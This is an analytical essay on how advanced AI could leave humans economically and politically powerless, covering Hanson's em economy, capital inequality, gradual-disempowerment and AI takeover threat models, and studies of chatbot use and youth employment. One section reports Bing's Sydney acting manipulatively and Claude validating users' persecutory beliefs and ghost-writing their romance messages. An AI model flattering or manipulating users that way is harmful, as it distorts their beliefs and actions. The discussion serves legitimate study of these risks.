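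Unlike horses, people can also own property, and they can live off it when their labour is no longer needed. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as wages collapse, because they will have income from investments and other sources. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company with a stake in automating work. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the argument does depend on people having something to invest. The resimulated dead arrive at Saturn with nothing to invest, so without free housing they would be in much the same position as the horses.

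## The Age of Em: humans who live on their investments

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes an economy in which uploads, which he calls ems (short for emulations), do nearly all the work and humans live on their investments. Humans lose their wages almost at once, but they keep their property and as a group become very rich. If he is right, humans can survive after the economy stops needing their labor, as long as they own part of it.

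### One worker, copied a million times

Hanson assumes that engineers will learn to copy brains before they learn to build human-level AI from scratch. He thought copying might take about a century and the alternative several centuries, partly because AI researchers had told him informally that their fields had come only 5 to 10% of the way in twenty years. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside much larger surveys of AI researchers and hadn't asked any neuroscientists about brain scanning. Hanson's guess looks poor now that companies have built very capable AI without scanning anyone's brain. This doesn't undermine his argument about wages, which requires only cheap copies of a good worker, but his hope that humans will keep their property depends more on the copies being people.

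In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson guessed that the first em might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. A company that needs a thousand programmers could then find one excellent programmer and copy her a thousand times. As long as an em earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another, and the extra copies push wages down to the rent on the hardware. For an em with a tiny robot body, Hanson puts subsistence at a few cubic centimetres of space, a few watts of power, occasional spare parts and a network connection, which is less than a human body needs to survive.

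Employers would copy only the people who suit the work best. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that Hanson expects the whole em population, perhaps trillions, to descend from between a few hundred and a thousand people. An employer could also give an em surgeon one good night's sleep, save her, and start every shift from the saved copy. When a copy got tired, it would finish its current operation and the employer would delete it. Hanson expects many ems to accept this because so many other copies of them carry on, and employers wouldn't need to copy anyone who objected.

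Ems can also run at different speeds. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says ems typically run a thousand times as fast as humans. Running slowly costs less, so even a poor em can retire. In Alexander's example, a year at human speed costs $100 in hardware and an em has saved $10. If it invests the $10 at 1% a year, the 10 cents of annual interest pays for one-thousandth of human speed indefinitely. The em then experiences about a week every twenty years.

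### Doubling every month

Hanson based his 2008 growth forecast on two earlier accelerations. He estimates that the number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years and the industrial economy every 15 years. Each change made growth 60 to 250 times faster. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. The article gives "a week to a month", which is rather faster than Hanson's ratios imply.

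In The Age of Em, Robin Hanson's baseline is an economy that doubles at least once a month, and he thinks it might eventually double every week or even every day. On his page for the book, he writes "every few weeks". He notes that today's machine shops and factories can make machines like the ones they contain in one to three months. Workers normally limit how fast a country can use new factories, because people take two decades to raise and train, but an em can be made in the time it takes to copy a file.

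The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, called the growth forecast the craziest claim in the book. He argued that planning rules alone could slow construction, and that each acceleration would run into further obstacles. Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have said the same before farming and before industry, and that a city or nation might dominate the world by removing the obstacles first. In his rejoinder, Bet On It's *The Age of Em*, Caplan gave monthly doubling of the economy a one-in-a-million chance even if ems arrive. That seems overconfident about something nobody has tried. But Hanson has only two earlier cases to extrapolate from, and his reply shows only that obstacles can eventually be overcome, which doesn't mean they all would be within a year or two.

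The whole era would last about a year or two. An em running at the typical speed would experience one or two thousand years in that time, and two years of monthly doublings would make the economy about 17 million times as large. Hanson doesn't try to predict what comes next.

### Retirement for everyone who can afford it

Hanson says in the MIT IDE interview: "Quickly, all humans must retire." Ems crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of Earth to people, at least for a while. A skyscraper-sized building might hold billions of ems a few millimetres tall, at rents too high for most humans. People live well elsewhere, because anyone who owns land or shares in the businesses that make and run the machines gets richer about as fast as the economy grows. Alexander imagines them spending enough on a cheeseburger to keep thousands of ems in luxury for life.

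Hanson describes the humans who live on their investments as marginalized. Caplan complained about the word in his original review for Econlib (2016), and later compared these humans to the majority shareholders of General Motors, who don't feel left out just because they never assemble a car.

People without shares are much worse off. "To survive, most humans would need assets other than their ability to work," Hanson told Gizmodo. Suppose that living costs $3,000 a month and investments double every month. Someone with $3,000 invested can spend each month's return and never run out. If she starts with $4,000, she has about $17 billion after two years. If she starts with $2,000, she can't pay her bills at the end of the second month.

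A gift of $4,000 in shares could therefore save someone with nothing, as long as she got it at the start and food didn't become more expensive. In Hanson's scenario, almost everyone could live well for a small sum, but somebody has to pay it before people go hungry.

Many people would need the gift. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and that 42% owned no stocks in 2022. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A cheap house in Kansas City is nearly useless to a robot factory, so its value won't double every month. The owner of a median-priced American house could sell it and buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might become very valuable once someone wants the land for solar panels. But she would have to sell the house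 while buyers still wanted it, and then find somewhere else to live.

### A growing fund with a shrinking share

Even people with shares can lose their place in the economy without ever becoming poorer. Suppose the economy grows by a fraction *g* each month, while a fund earns a return *r* and its owners then spend a fraction *c* of what they have. Each month, the fund's share of the economy is multiplied by

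(1 + *r*)(1 − *c*) / (1 + *g*).

Take a pension fund that begins with 1% of an economy that doubles every month (*g* = 1). This is what it would have after two years:

| What happens to the fund each month | Growth in its value | Its share of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| It earns 100%, and its owners spend nothing | 16.8 million times | 1% |
| It earns 95%, and its owners spend nothing | 9.1 million times | 0.54% |
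| It earns 95%, and its owners then spend a tenth of the fund | 730,000 times | 0.043% |
| It earns 100%, and its owners spend half the return | 16,800 times | 0.001% |

Nobody in the table is poor. The pensioners who spend half their returns end up 16,800 times richer, although their share of the economy falls to a thousandth of what it was.

Whether the smaller share matters depends on what the pensioners want to buy. Machines can make more food, clothes and houses as the economy grows, so the fund's absolute value determines how much of these the pensioners can afford. But in Barnett's model, land rents rise as fast as the economy does, so a fund whose share has fallen to a thousandth of what it was can rent only a thousandth as much land. Pensioners who already own their land can stay on it as long as nobody taxes it at its market value, but tenants could become unable to afford a place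 to live, even if they can afford plenty of everything else.

### Who inherits the capital

Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, expect the differences in the table to determine who will own the wealth of the future. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because each extra piece of equipment adds less than the one before, just as a carpenter has little use for a third hammer. Returns therefore fall as equipment accumulates, while better-equipped workers become more valuable and their wages rise. So in developed countries, owners of capital have received between 20 and 40% of national income, with no lasting upward trend. Once robots can use the equipment too, adding more of it no longer requires more workers, and Trammell and Patel expect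 the owners' share of income to approach 100%.

Capital would then gradually pass to whoever started with the most, saved the most and took the right amount of risk. The Kelly rule, one way to choose that amount, is to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, which roughly means seeking growth without ever betting enough to be ruined. Workers can rebuild their savings after a spending spree, but Trammell and Patel think a family living entirely on capital could essentially never catch up.

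They also give a reason to expect ordinary funds to earn slightly less than the economy grows. The fastest-growing companies are often private, and small investors can't easily buy into them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

Critics have questioned both the economics of the argument and its assumptions. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht notes that most studies find that firms don't easily replace workers with capital, though he finds it plausible that they will once robots can do enough of the work. Those studies can't settle the matter, because they predate the machines in the forecast. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the argument's assumptions, including an unstated one that the world will go on supporting humanity and letting it thrive. This seems to be the more serious objection, because inequality between human families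 matters much less if the minds running the economy stop honouring shares owned by humans.

Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries. Fast growth makes coordination harder. Suppose an investor starts with equal amounts in two countries and, when one raises its tax, puts all new money into the other. If investments return 5% a year, the investor will have twice as much capital in the low-tax country after a little over eight years. At 100% a year, it takes a year at most. They also suggest that governments may need to limit how fast people spend, so that the poorest don't use up the assets they and their heirs will have to live on.

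The government could also fund a basic income by taxing human spending. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) think that this may work well when AI first displaces labour, but may fail later, as autonomous AI systems take up more of the economy's resources and human spending becomes a smaller share of the economy. They then compare taxing the AI systems to managing a fishery. The government has to leave the systems enough resources to grow, just as a fishery has to leave enough fish to breed, and the best tax rate depends on how much people care about the future. This assumes that the systems can't refuse to pay.

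### Would ems leave human property alone?

Hanson gives several reasons why ems might not take humans' property even though they could. The two groups would use the same or closely connected laws, banks and political systems, so it would be hard to cancel humans' shares without making every other share look less safe. Rich ems would have reason to fear a precedent that might later be used against them. Many ems would have friends and relations who were still human. Retired ems, like humans, would be slow and live on savings, and Hanson thinks they might become a powerful lobby for the rights of the slow and rich.

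Caplan replied that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the risk would come to about 40% in one human year, because so many generations would pass. That figure requires around a hundred generations. At Hanson's typical speed, about forty generations of 25 subjective years each would pass in a human year, which makes the risk 18% in one year and 33% in two. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same for every generation, though long-established property rights might become safer with age. Hanson answered only that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees. Caplan's question to him about what was wrong with the argument still deserves an answer.

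Hanson's two accounts also conflict. In 2008 he argued that robots well integrated into human society would be unlikely to exterminate people. Short and tall people don't go to war, he wrote, because they trade, make friends and marry, whereas wars happen between largely separate nations and ethnic groups. But in the book, people live far from the em cities and do no work that ems need, which makes ems and people look much more like two separate nations. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, Caplan predicts that ems would form a separate identity within a few of their own generations, and that this could lead to genocide.

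The ems might not stay in a few cities for long either. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth. If energy use doubled every month along with the economy, the ems would need all of that sunlight after thirteen months, within Hanson's year or two. They could use less energy per unit of output, or they could go into space.

A commenter under the reply to Caplan at Overcoming Bias calculates that they could enclose the sun in about two years if industry began with the world's annual cement production of two billion tons, doubled its output every month and made solar cells a thousandth of a millimetre thick. For a shell at Earth's distance from the sun, those figures give closer to two and a half years. In Stross's novel, the same job is still unfinished after several decades.

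### An economy with nobody in it

Alexander thinks the ems themselves might not stay human for long. In his review he imagines employers giving them the equivalent of a permanent dose of stimulants, removing their interest in sex, and controlling the part of the brain that produces pleasure. An em would then want to think only about its task. He sees almost no interesting difference between such a world and one without people, and doubts that calling its workers conscious would even mean much.

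Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that this underrates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and friendships help people get ahead at work. He added that Alexander, who wrote long essays while holding a demanding job as a psychiatrist, was the sort of person an em economy would copy more or less as he was.

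This is a good argument against removing most of the mind at once, but it is less reassuring about small changes. A commenter under the same post points out that a company would switch to an em that did the same work with 10% less computing power, and that whoever made the change could collect a licence fee from the whole industry. Many such changes could add up over a thousand years of em life. Hanson confines his claim to the early part of the era and offers no long-term assurances.

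The review also describes an economy with no people left in it, an idea Alexander takes loosely from the philosopher Nick Land. This economy resembles Critch's production web, except that the owners are software too. In Alexander's example, a company that makes electric-car batteries ends up with software as its inventor, workers, chief executive and investor, and sells only to automated trucking firms. The economy could keep growing, and even colonize other planets, without anyone benefiting.

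Readers objected that somebody has to own the companies and buy the batteries. In Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander largely agreed. The first companies sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should ultimately serve a human being. Human investors should likewise be the "stockholders of last resort". He could think of a few ways this might fail. A steel company that bought only mining robots and a robot company that bought only steel might trade with each other forever. Small departures from what customers want could also build up over a hundred layers of suppliers. And rich people might give software goals of its own, such as paying for research in mathematics.

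Alexander didn't think endowed software would matter much, because if it held 0.1% of the money, the other 99.9% would still go towards what people wanted. But software that reinvested everything, as Stross's self-owning companies could, would outgrow people who spend part of their returns. If capital doubled every month and people spent half their returns, software that started with 0.1% of the money would overtake them after two years. At a more usual return of 5% a year, it would take almost three centuries. In Trammell and Patel's account, the most patient savers eventually own nearly everything, and those savers could be software. Bayern's companies without members would have no ultimate stockholder.

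Alexander doubted his own scenario for a different reason. He expected superintelligence to emerge in a laboratory and change everything before anyone could build an economy around it. But he thought Hanson's assumptions would lead to a scenario like his if the workers weren't humanlike. He also worried that regulators would be up against much cleverer opponents looking for loopholes. His most hopeful thought was that the companies might agree on a rule of law among themselves to protect growth, though he wasn't sure it would forbid killing people.

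### Ems and the Vile Offspring

Alexander described the economy of the Vile Offspring as "mostly a black box". Hanson's book explains that economy only in part, because he can describe his workers in such detail only by making them copies of people. The two scenarios are similar in outline but involve different kinds of new minds.

| | *The Age of Em* | *Accelerando* |
|---|---|---|
| New minds | Copies of up to a thousand people | Posthumans and self-owning companies |
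| Human work | Pays too little to live on | Has no buyers among the Vile Offspring |
| Property | People keep land and shares | The novel never says who owned Earth |
| Human income | Returns on investment | Free basics and trade with one another |
| Where people live | Outside the em cities, at least for a while | Saturn, then other stars |

When change is fastest in Stross's novel, the solar system still resembles Hanson's world fairly closely. According to a bulletin in *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, the solar system's inhabitants all remember being human, and almost half were born before 2000. Many would have had savings, friends and legal rights from before the change. By the 2080s, the dominant minds are much stranger.

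Friendship is the part of Hanson's hope that depends most on how closely the new minds resemble humans. An em remembers its parents, but a mind assembled from spare personality modules may have none to remember. The lobby of retired ems also depends on this resemblance, since only a mind that wants something besides work has a reason to retire. Even among ems, both the friendship and the lobby could weaken after a few hundred subjective years.

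Minds don't have to be much alike to share a legal system. Companies already use the same banks as people. But people need to be able to read a contract, check an account and win a case, and they can do none of these in Economics 2.0. Someone at Saturn might own shares worth as much as a planet and have no idea how to collect the dividend. Fear of setting a bad precedent would also protect humans less from the Vile Offspring than from ems. Rich ems would find it hard to write a rule that took property from humans but spared ems, because their minds are so similar. The Vile Offspring could confiscate property from everyone who can't use Economics 2.0, and their own property would not be at risk.

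Humans' investments can grow whether or not the ems resemble humans, as long as somebody honours the shares. The ems' preference for staying in their cities doesn't depend on that resemblance either. It comes from their speed, as does the Vile Offspring's reluctance to travel to other stars. But neither the growing investments nor the ems' preference for cities protects people once the cities need their land.

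Caplan thinks instead that AIs are dangerous if they resemble people. If they are "psychologically robot-like", he expects people to stay in charge of business and politics, because the machines won't want to replace them. If they are like people, he expects them to treat us as conquerors have often treated the conquered. He is probably right that human nature would bring both benefits and dangers in an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than we do. But the Vile Offspring are neither obedient machines nor human enough to share a legal system with people, and they still take Earth.

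## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence over economy, culture and state

People who live on their investments at present depend on courts, police forces and governments to uphold their ownership. These institutions are staffed by people and funded by their taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such institutions serve people partly because they need people to function. If AI could do the work instead, people might gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

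### Why institutions serve people

The argument has six steps:

1. Markets, governments and other institutions broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep institutions this way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because institutions need their work.
3. If institutions need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
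4. Where institutions already reward something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence over one institution makes it easier to lose influence over the others.
6. If enough institutions go wrong together, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to stay alive.

People sometimes steer the economy deliberately, for example by striking or boycotting a company, but usually they do so without thinking. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all want her money, and she has money mainly because somebody wants her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has made up about 60% for over a century. If AI did the customer's job and nobody replaced her income, the farmers, shippers and baristas would have one less reason to supply coffee.

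States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants skilled workers has to pay for schools. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. Even a dictator needs police officers, and some of them may refuse an order.

Culture, which here includes beliefs and habits as well as art, needs people to carry it. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today. An idea that is bad for its believers' survival tends to die out with them, which limits how much harm ideas can do. If AIs could hold and spread ideas too, that limit would no longer apply.

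Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and this text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce a similar character in Meta's Llama 3.1. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because it was easy for machines to reproduce.

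Firms have an incentive to replace people with AI because their rivals may do so first, software is easy to copy, and laws on minimum wages, workplace safety and payroll taxes apply only to human staff. Expectations can also speed up the change. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer will train as translators, and publishers may then have to use AI whether or not it translates better.

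### Losing a share and losing a living

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over the economy, like the pensioners who get richer while their fund's share of the economy shrinks. Prosperity could hide the change until most of the economy is performing "human-incomprehensible calculations" for purposes unrelated to people.

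In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AIs might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop serving them because they make up so little of the market. Some goods could still be cheap, so a person might have an endless supply of films made just for her but be unable to afford a tomato.

The same distinction applies to culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative cultural disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped these peoples make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, but they have little influence over the culture of the countries they live in. In absolute cultural disempowerment, AI systems might use people as a resource in ideological battles that those people barely understand.

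Under relative disempowerment, citizens still vote, but their politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Under absolute disempowerment, only machines can understand the law, and the government treats its citizens as a security risk.

A smaller share can matter even to someone who is comfortable, partly because she may need influence later to protect her comfort. If she can't affect prices, laws or public opinion, she has no obvious way to stop a relative loss from becoming an absolute one.

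### How one loss leads to another

People normally rely on one institution to correct another. If companies behave badly, voters can elect a government that regulates them. But companies can use their money to influence the government and the voters, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of firms that profit from replacing people, and expect them to spend some of the extra profit on further influence.

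Even a sensible remedy for poverty can reduce people's influence over the state. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This deals with poverty, but people now depend on the government for their living, and it no longer depends on them for taxes. If it later treats them badly, they have lost one of their main ways to put pressure on it.

How far this goes depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose people lose 10% of their original influence, and each loss causes another that is *k* times as large. The total loss is then

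10% × (1 + *k* + *k*² + ...) = 10% / (1 − *k*).

If *k* is 0.5, people end up losing 20%. If it is 0.9, they lose everything. A backlash would make *k* negative. If people won back half of each loss, the other side then recovered half of that, and so on, the total loss would settle at just under 7%. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons for thinking that losses can spread, but they don't estimate how strongly, so their argument shows that a complete loss is possible without showing that it is likely.

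### States that don't need their citizens

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI's effect on the state to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries that depend on oil or minerals to do less for ordinary people than countries with more varied economies. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from such a resource and relatively little from taxing its citizens. They expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentives as a rentier state, with much more at stake. In an earlier essay with the same title, Drago quotes Laine's view that AI that replaces labour "reduces the incentives for society to care about humans".

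Some made-up figures show how the incentive changes. If a government collected $10 billion from workers and $1 billion from oil, a general strike that halved what workers paid would reduce its revenue by about 45%. If it instead collected $1 billion from workers and $100 billion from data centres, the same strike would reduce its revenue by about 0.5%. It could then ignore the strike, especially if the strikers weren't doing any work it needed.

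Rivalry between countries could further weaken the position of citizens. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note that a country's power used to depend on its wealth and population. They expect it to depend increasingly on the number of advanced AI chips the country has and the capability of its AI systems. A government worried about its neighbours would then have a reason to prioritise chips over schools.

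Not all oil states fit the pattern, however. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) described Kuwait as a rentier state with real, though limited, democratic politics. Its parliament questioned ministers about possible corruption, and competing elites had an interest in modernizing the country, although the ruling family still had the final word. In 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one.

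Kuwait and Norway suggest that a state can keep listening to citizens whose taxes it doesn't need, but that it helps to have strong institutions before the oil money arrives. This is encouraging for today's democracies. However, the comparison with oil may understate the risk from AI, because Kuwait and Norway still need people to staff ministries and put down riots, and a state with sufficiently capable AI might not.

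### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the theory leaves out most of what people do when technology threatens them. He calls such scenarios "insufficiently sociologically specified". In his view, they cover in detail how one loss causes another, but include little about how a loss might provoke opposition that slows or reverses it. This amounts to assuming that *k* in the formula is positive.

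His examples of opposition include English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for limits on the use of AI, and campaigners have held hunger strikes and tried to poison training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize than weavers did. Jedlička expects some people to depend on the AI industry for their living and defend it, while others lose their jobs and form a movement against it.

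People also react to what they believe is coming. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and a prediction of disempowerment could likewise start the political fight that prevents it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect a technological one. Outcomes would probably differ between countries. He thinks the European Union's labour protections might reduce the harm, and the Chinese government could control both the technology and what people hear about it.

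This criticism weakens the idea of a smooth, worldwide decline, but resistance can fail. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The British government sent soldiers against them, and it needed those soldiers to obey. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could predict unrest and stop it without relying on anyone's obedience. Jedlička acknowledges this point but thinks Kulveit and colleagues rely on it too heavily. Whether he is right depends on timing, since people have far more bargaining power if they strike before they become replaceable.

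Differences between countries help only if the more cautious ones can withstand competition from the rest. Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries which limit AI to protect their citizens will fall behind those that don't, leaving the most powerful economies in the countries where people have the least say. International agreements could prevent this, but only if governments that distrust one another keep them.

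The claim that humans would lose influence permanently needs a separate argument. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the path into handing over authority, losing real influence, and losing any realistic way to get it back. The first doesn't by itself cause the other two. A city that lets software run its buses can still replace the software if somebody has the legal power to do so and an alternative exists. The argument for gradual disempowerment covers how people hand over authority in more detail than why they could never take it back.

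### AIs that do what their owners want

Another objection is that people would keep control if their AIs served them well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that human wages will disappear but considers who would get the income instead. If AIs aren't paid, it all goes to the human owners of capital. If AIs are paid, they could multiply until their pay only covered their running costs, or governments could tax their pay at more than half and give the money to people. AIs could also invest on their owners' behalf.

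The notes apply the same reasoning to culture and politics. As long as people have the money, AIs that make films or write news have to please them. People who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are doing well. The leaders of a few countries and companies could each ask a truthful, superintelligent adviser whether they were about to lose power, and it is hard to see why all of them would carry on if the answer were yes.

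The writer concludes that power would probably become concentrated in a few human hands. The writer guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power, even though engineers have made AIs do what people intend, are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI. For most people, the difference between everyone losing power and a few people keeping it is smaller than it sounds, because a tenant who can't earn a living or influence her government isn't much better off if a few billionaires still can.

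It also matters whom the AIs obey. An AI run by a tax office or a company might faithfully serve that institution without serving any particular person. Defenders of the gradual-disempowerment argument point to the British king, in whose name officials collect taxes that he has no power to spend. If government AIs instead obeyed a president personally, the country would be much closer to dictatorship.

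The example of the king supports both sides. It shows that formal power can outlive real power by centuries, but kings didn't lose real power only through gradual change. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II later fled when William of Orange invaded. If the comparison holds, AIs or the institutions that use them might have to take power by force at some point, which is closer to the usual picture of an AI takeover.

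Owners also depend more on the law once they have no wages. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while someone who lives entirely on her shares may have nothing left if she loses them. Demand doesn't fully control culture, because culture also shapes what people demand. A company selling the most persuasive AI companion might change its customers' idea of a good life and then fully meet the demand it created.

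Later in the same notes, the writer tries to improve the argument and finds the new version more convincing than expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies are split among several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for customers. The AIs don't seek power, but they waste some resources on pointless goals of their own. People who tolerate this get ahead of people who don't, and they gradually adopt beliefs that justify it, such as that they have no right to judge an AI for wanting to make paperclips.

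Most of these people don't want to hear that they are squandering the future, so they buy AIs that play it down. Truthful AIs remain available, but fewer and fewer people trust them. People who see the problem disapprove of AI companies, so they start fewer of them, and their share of the economy shrinks.

This version has another difficulty, according to the notes. Companies would have millions of AIs working on making AI more trustworthy, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. Fairly trustworthy AIs should soon fix the remaining faults, and if the AIs were sabotaging the work, the problem would no longer be gradual disempowerment. For this version to work, AIs would have to stay slightly untrustworthy for years, which could happen if companies could fix the faults but customers didn't want them to.

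### Waiting for voters and owners to act

According to the notes, people are also likely to respond as the danger becomes clearer, since a gradual process leaves time to study it. Everyone has more reason to act as things get worse. Only a few powerful people would have to agree on a slowdown, and because they deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish a rival who broke the agreement.

They might still fail to agree on how to share the benefits. Some might also be happy to stay rich and powerful for another hundred years and then let their AIs take over. Anyone who accepted this could put more resources into competing now, which would push more cautious rivals to do the same.

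Voters would have to notice the problem first. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which governments rush from one visible crisis to the next, handing out emergency aid when an industry collapses but doing nothing about a slow decline in people's economic role. That decline is harder to notice because factory closures make the news, while jobs that companies never advertise usually don't. The scenario is speculation about a period decades away, though it describes a familiar weakness of governments.

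*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that voters might also fail to act because AI will already have changed what they want. In its account, disempowerment begins in culture, because people's values affect how they vote, and their votes affect how governments regulate the economy. This order is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The paper cites a 2014 chapter for the claim that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust across society, but the chapter is too early to have observed most of that.

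Kulveit and colleagues list things governments could do in the meantime, such as requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AIs can own, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect most limits on AI to be temporary. Companies have a strong reason to get round a limit that costs them a lot of money. Kulveit and colleagues would also like to give people AI delegates that could argue for their interests quickly enough to keep up, which again raises the question of whom the delegates obey. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

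### What happens in chatbot conversations

Over 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week in 2025, so researchers can already look for signs that AI is affecting people's judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

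By this definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it leaves her holding false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really hers, or acting against her values. Losing a skill doesn't count unless she needs it to avoid one of these outcomes. A driver who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars isn't disempowered in this sense.

One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version graded the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The researchers compared some of the grades with those of human raters, and more than 95% were within one level, a fairly loose test on a four-level scale.

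The grades mostly measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person did next. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for her.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
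| Signs of actions against the user's values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs of a severely vulnerable user | About 1 in 300 |

In some of the worst conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote all of a user's messages in a romance and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one. Some users who sent such messages later said "it wasn't me".

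The rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always return to say so.

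A separate set of conversations, which users had chosen to rate, also supports the theory. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, as one would expect if customers preferred flattering advisers. Such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why. The mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

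Sharma and colleagues suggest how individual cases could affect society. People working with AIs may replace people working alone before AIs replace people outright. If the AI's values shape the result more than the worker's do, more and more work will reflect values that nobody chose. The study doesn't test this, and it can't detect the losses that matter most in the theory of gradual disempowerment, because someone could use chatbots wisely every day and still lose her job and her influence over the government.

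### Young workers and their missing jobs

The clearest sign that AI may be replacing workers comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data on millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence that people across the economy were losing their jobs to AI. But between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in less exposed ones.

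If the exposed group had kept pace, it would have grown from 100 workers to 110. Instead it shrank to 89, which is about 19% smaller than it would have been. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, a summary of the findings, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that firms seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Base pay has changed much less than employment, so there is little sign yet of the falling wages in the economists' models.

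The losses are mostly in jobs where AI does a task for people rather than helping them do it. Young people have lost ground in work that relies on knowledge they could get from a textbook, while experienced workers have gained in work that relies on knowledge from practice. People get that practice by having a first job, so if firms stop training beginners, they may later run short of experienced staff and have to automate those jobs as well, much as in the example of the translators.

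AI may not be the main cause. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. It also remains when they exclude technology firms and account for remote work and for how strongly rising rates affected different jobs.

But they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the differences began before many people used AI, and that the gap is larger in their data than in national surveys. They also acknowledge that estimates allowing for changes in each firm's overall hiring depend a good deal on how they set up the calculation.

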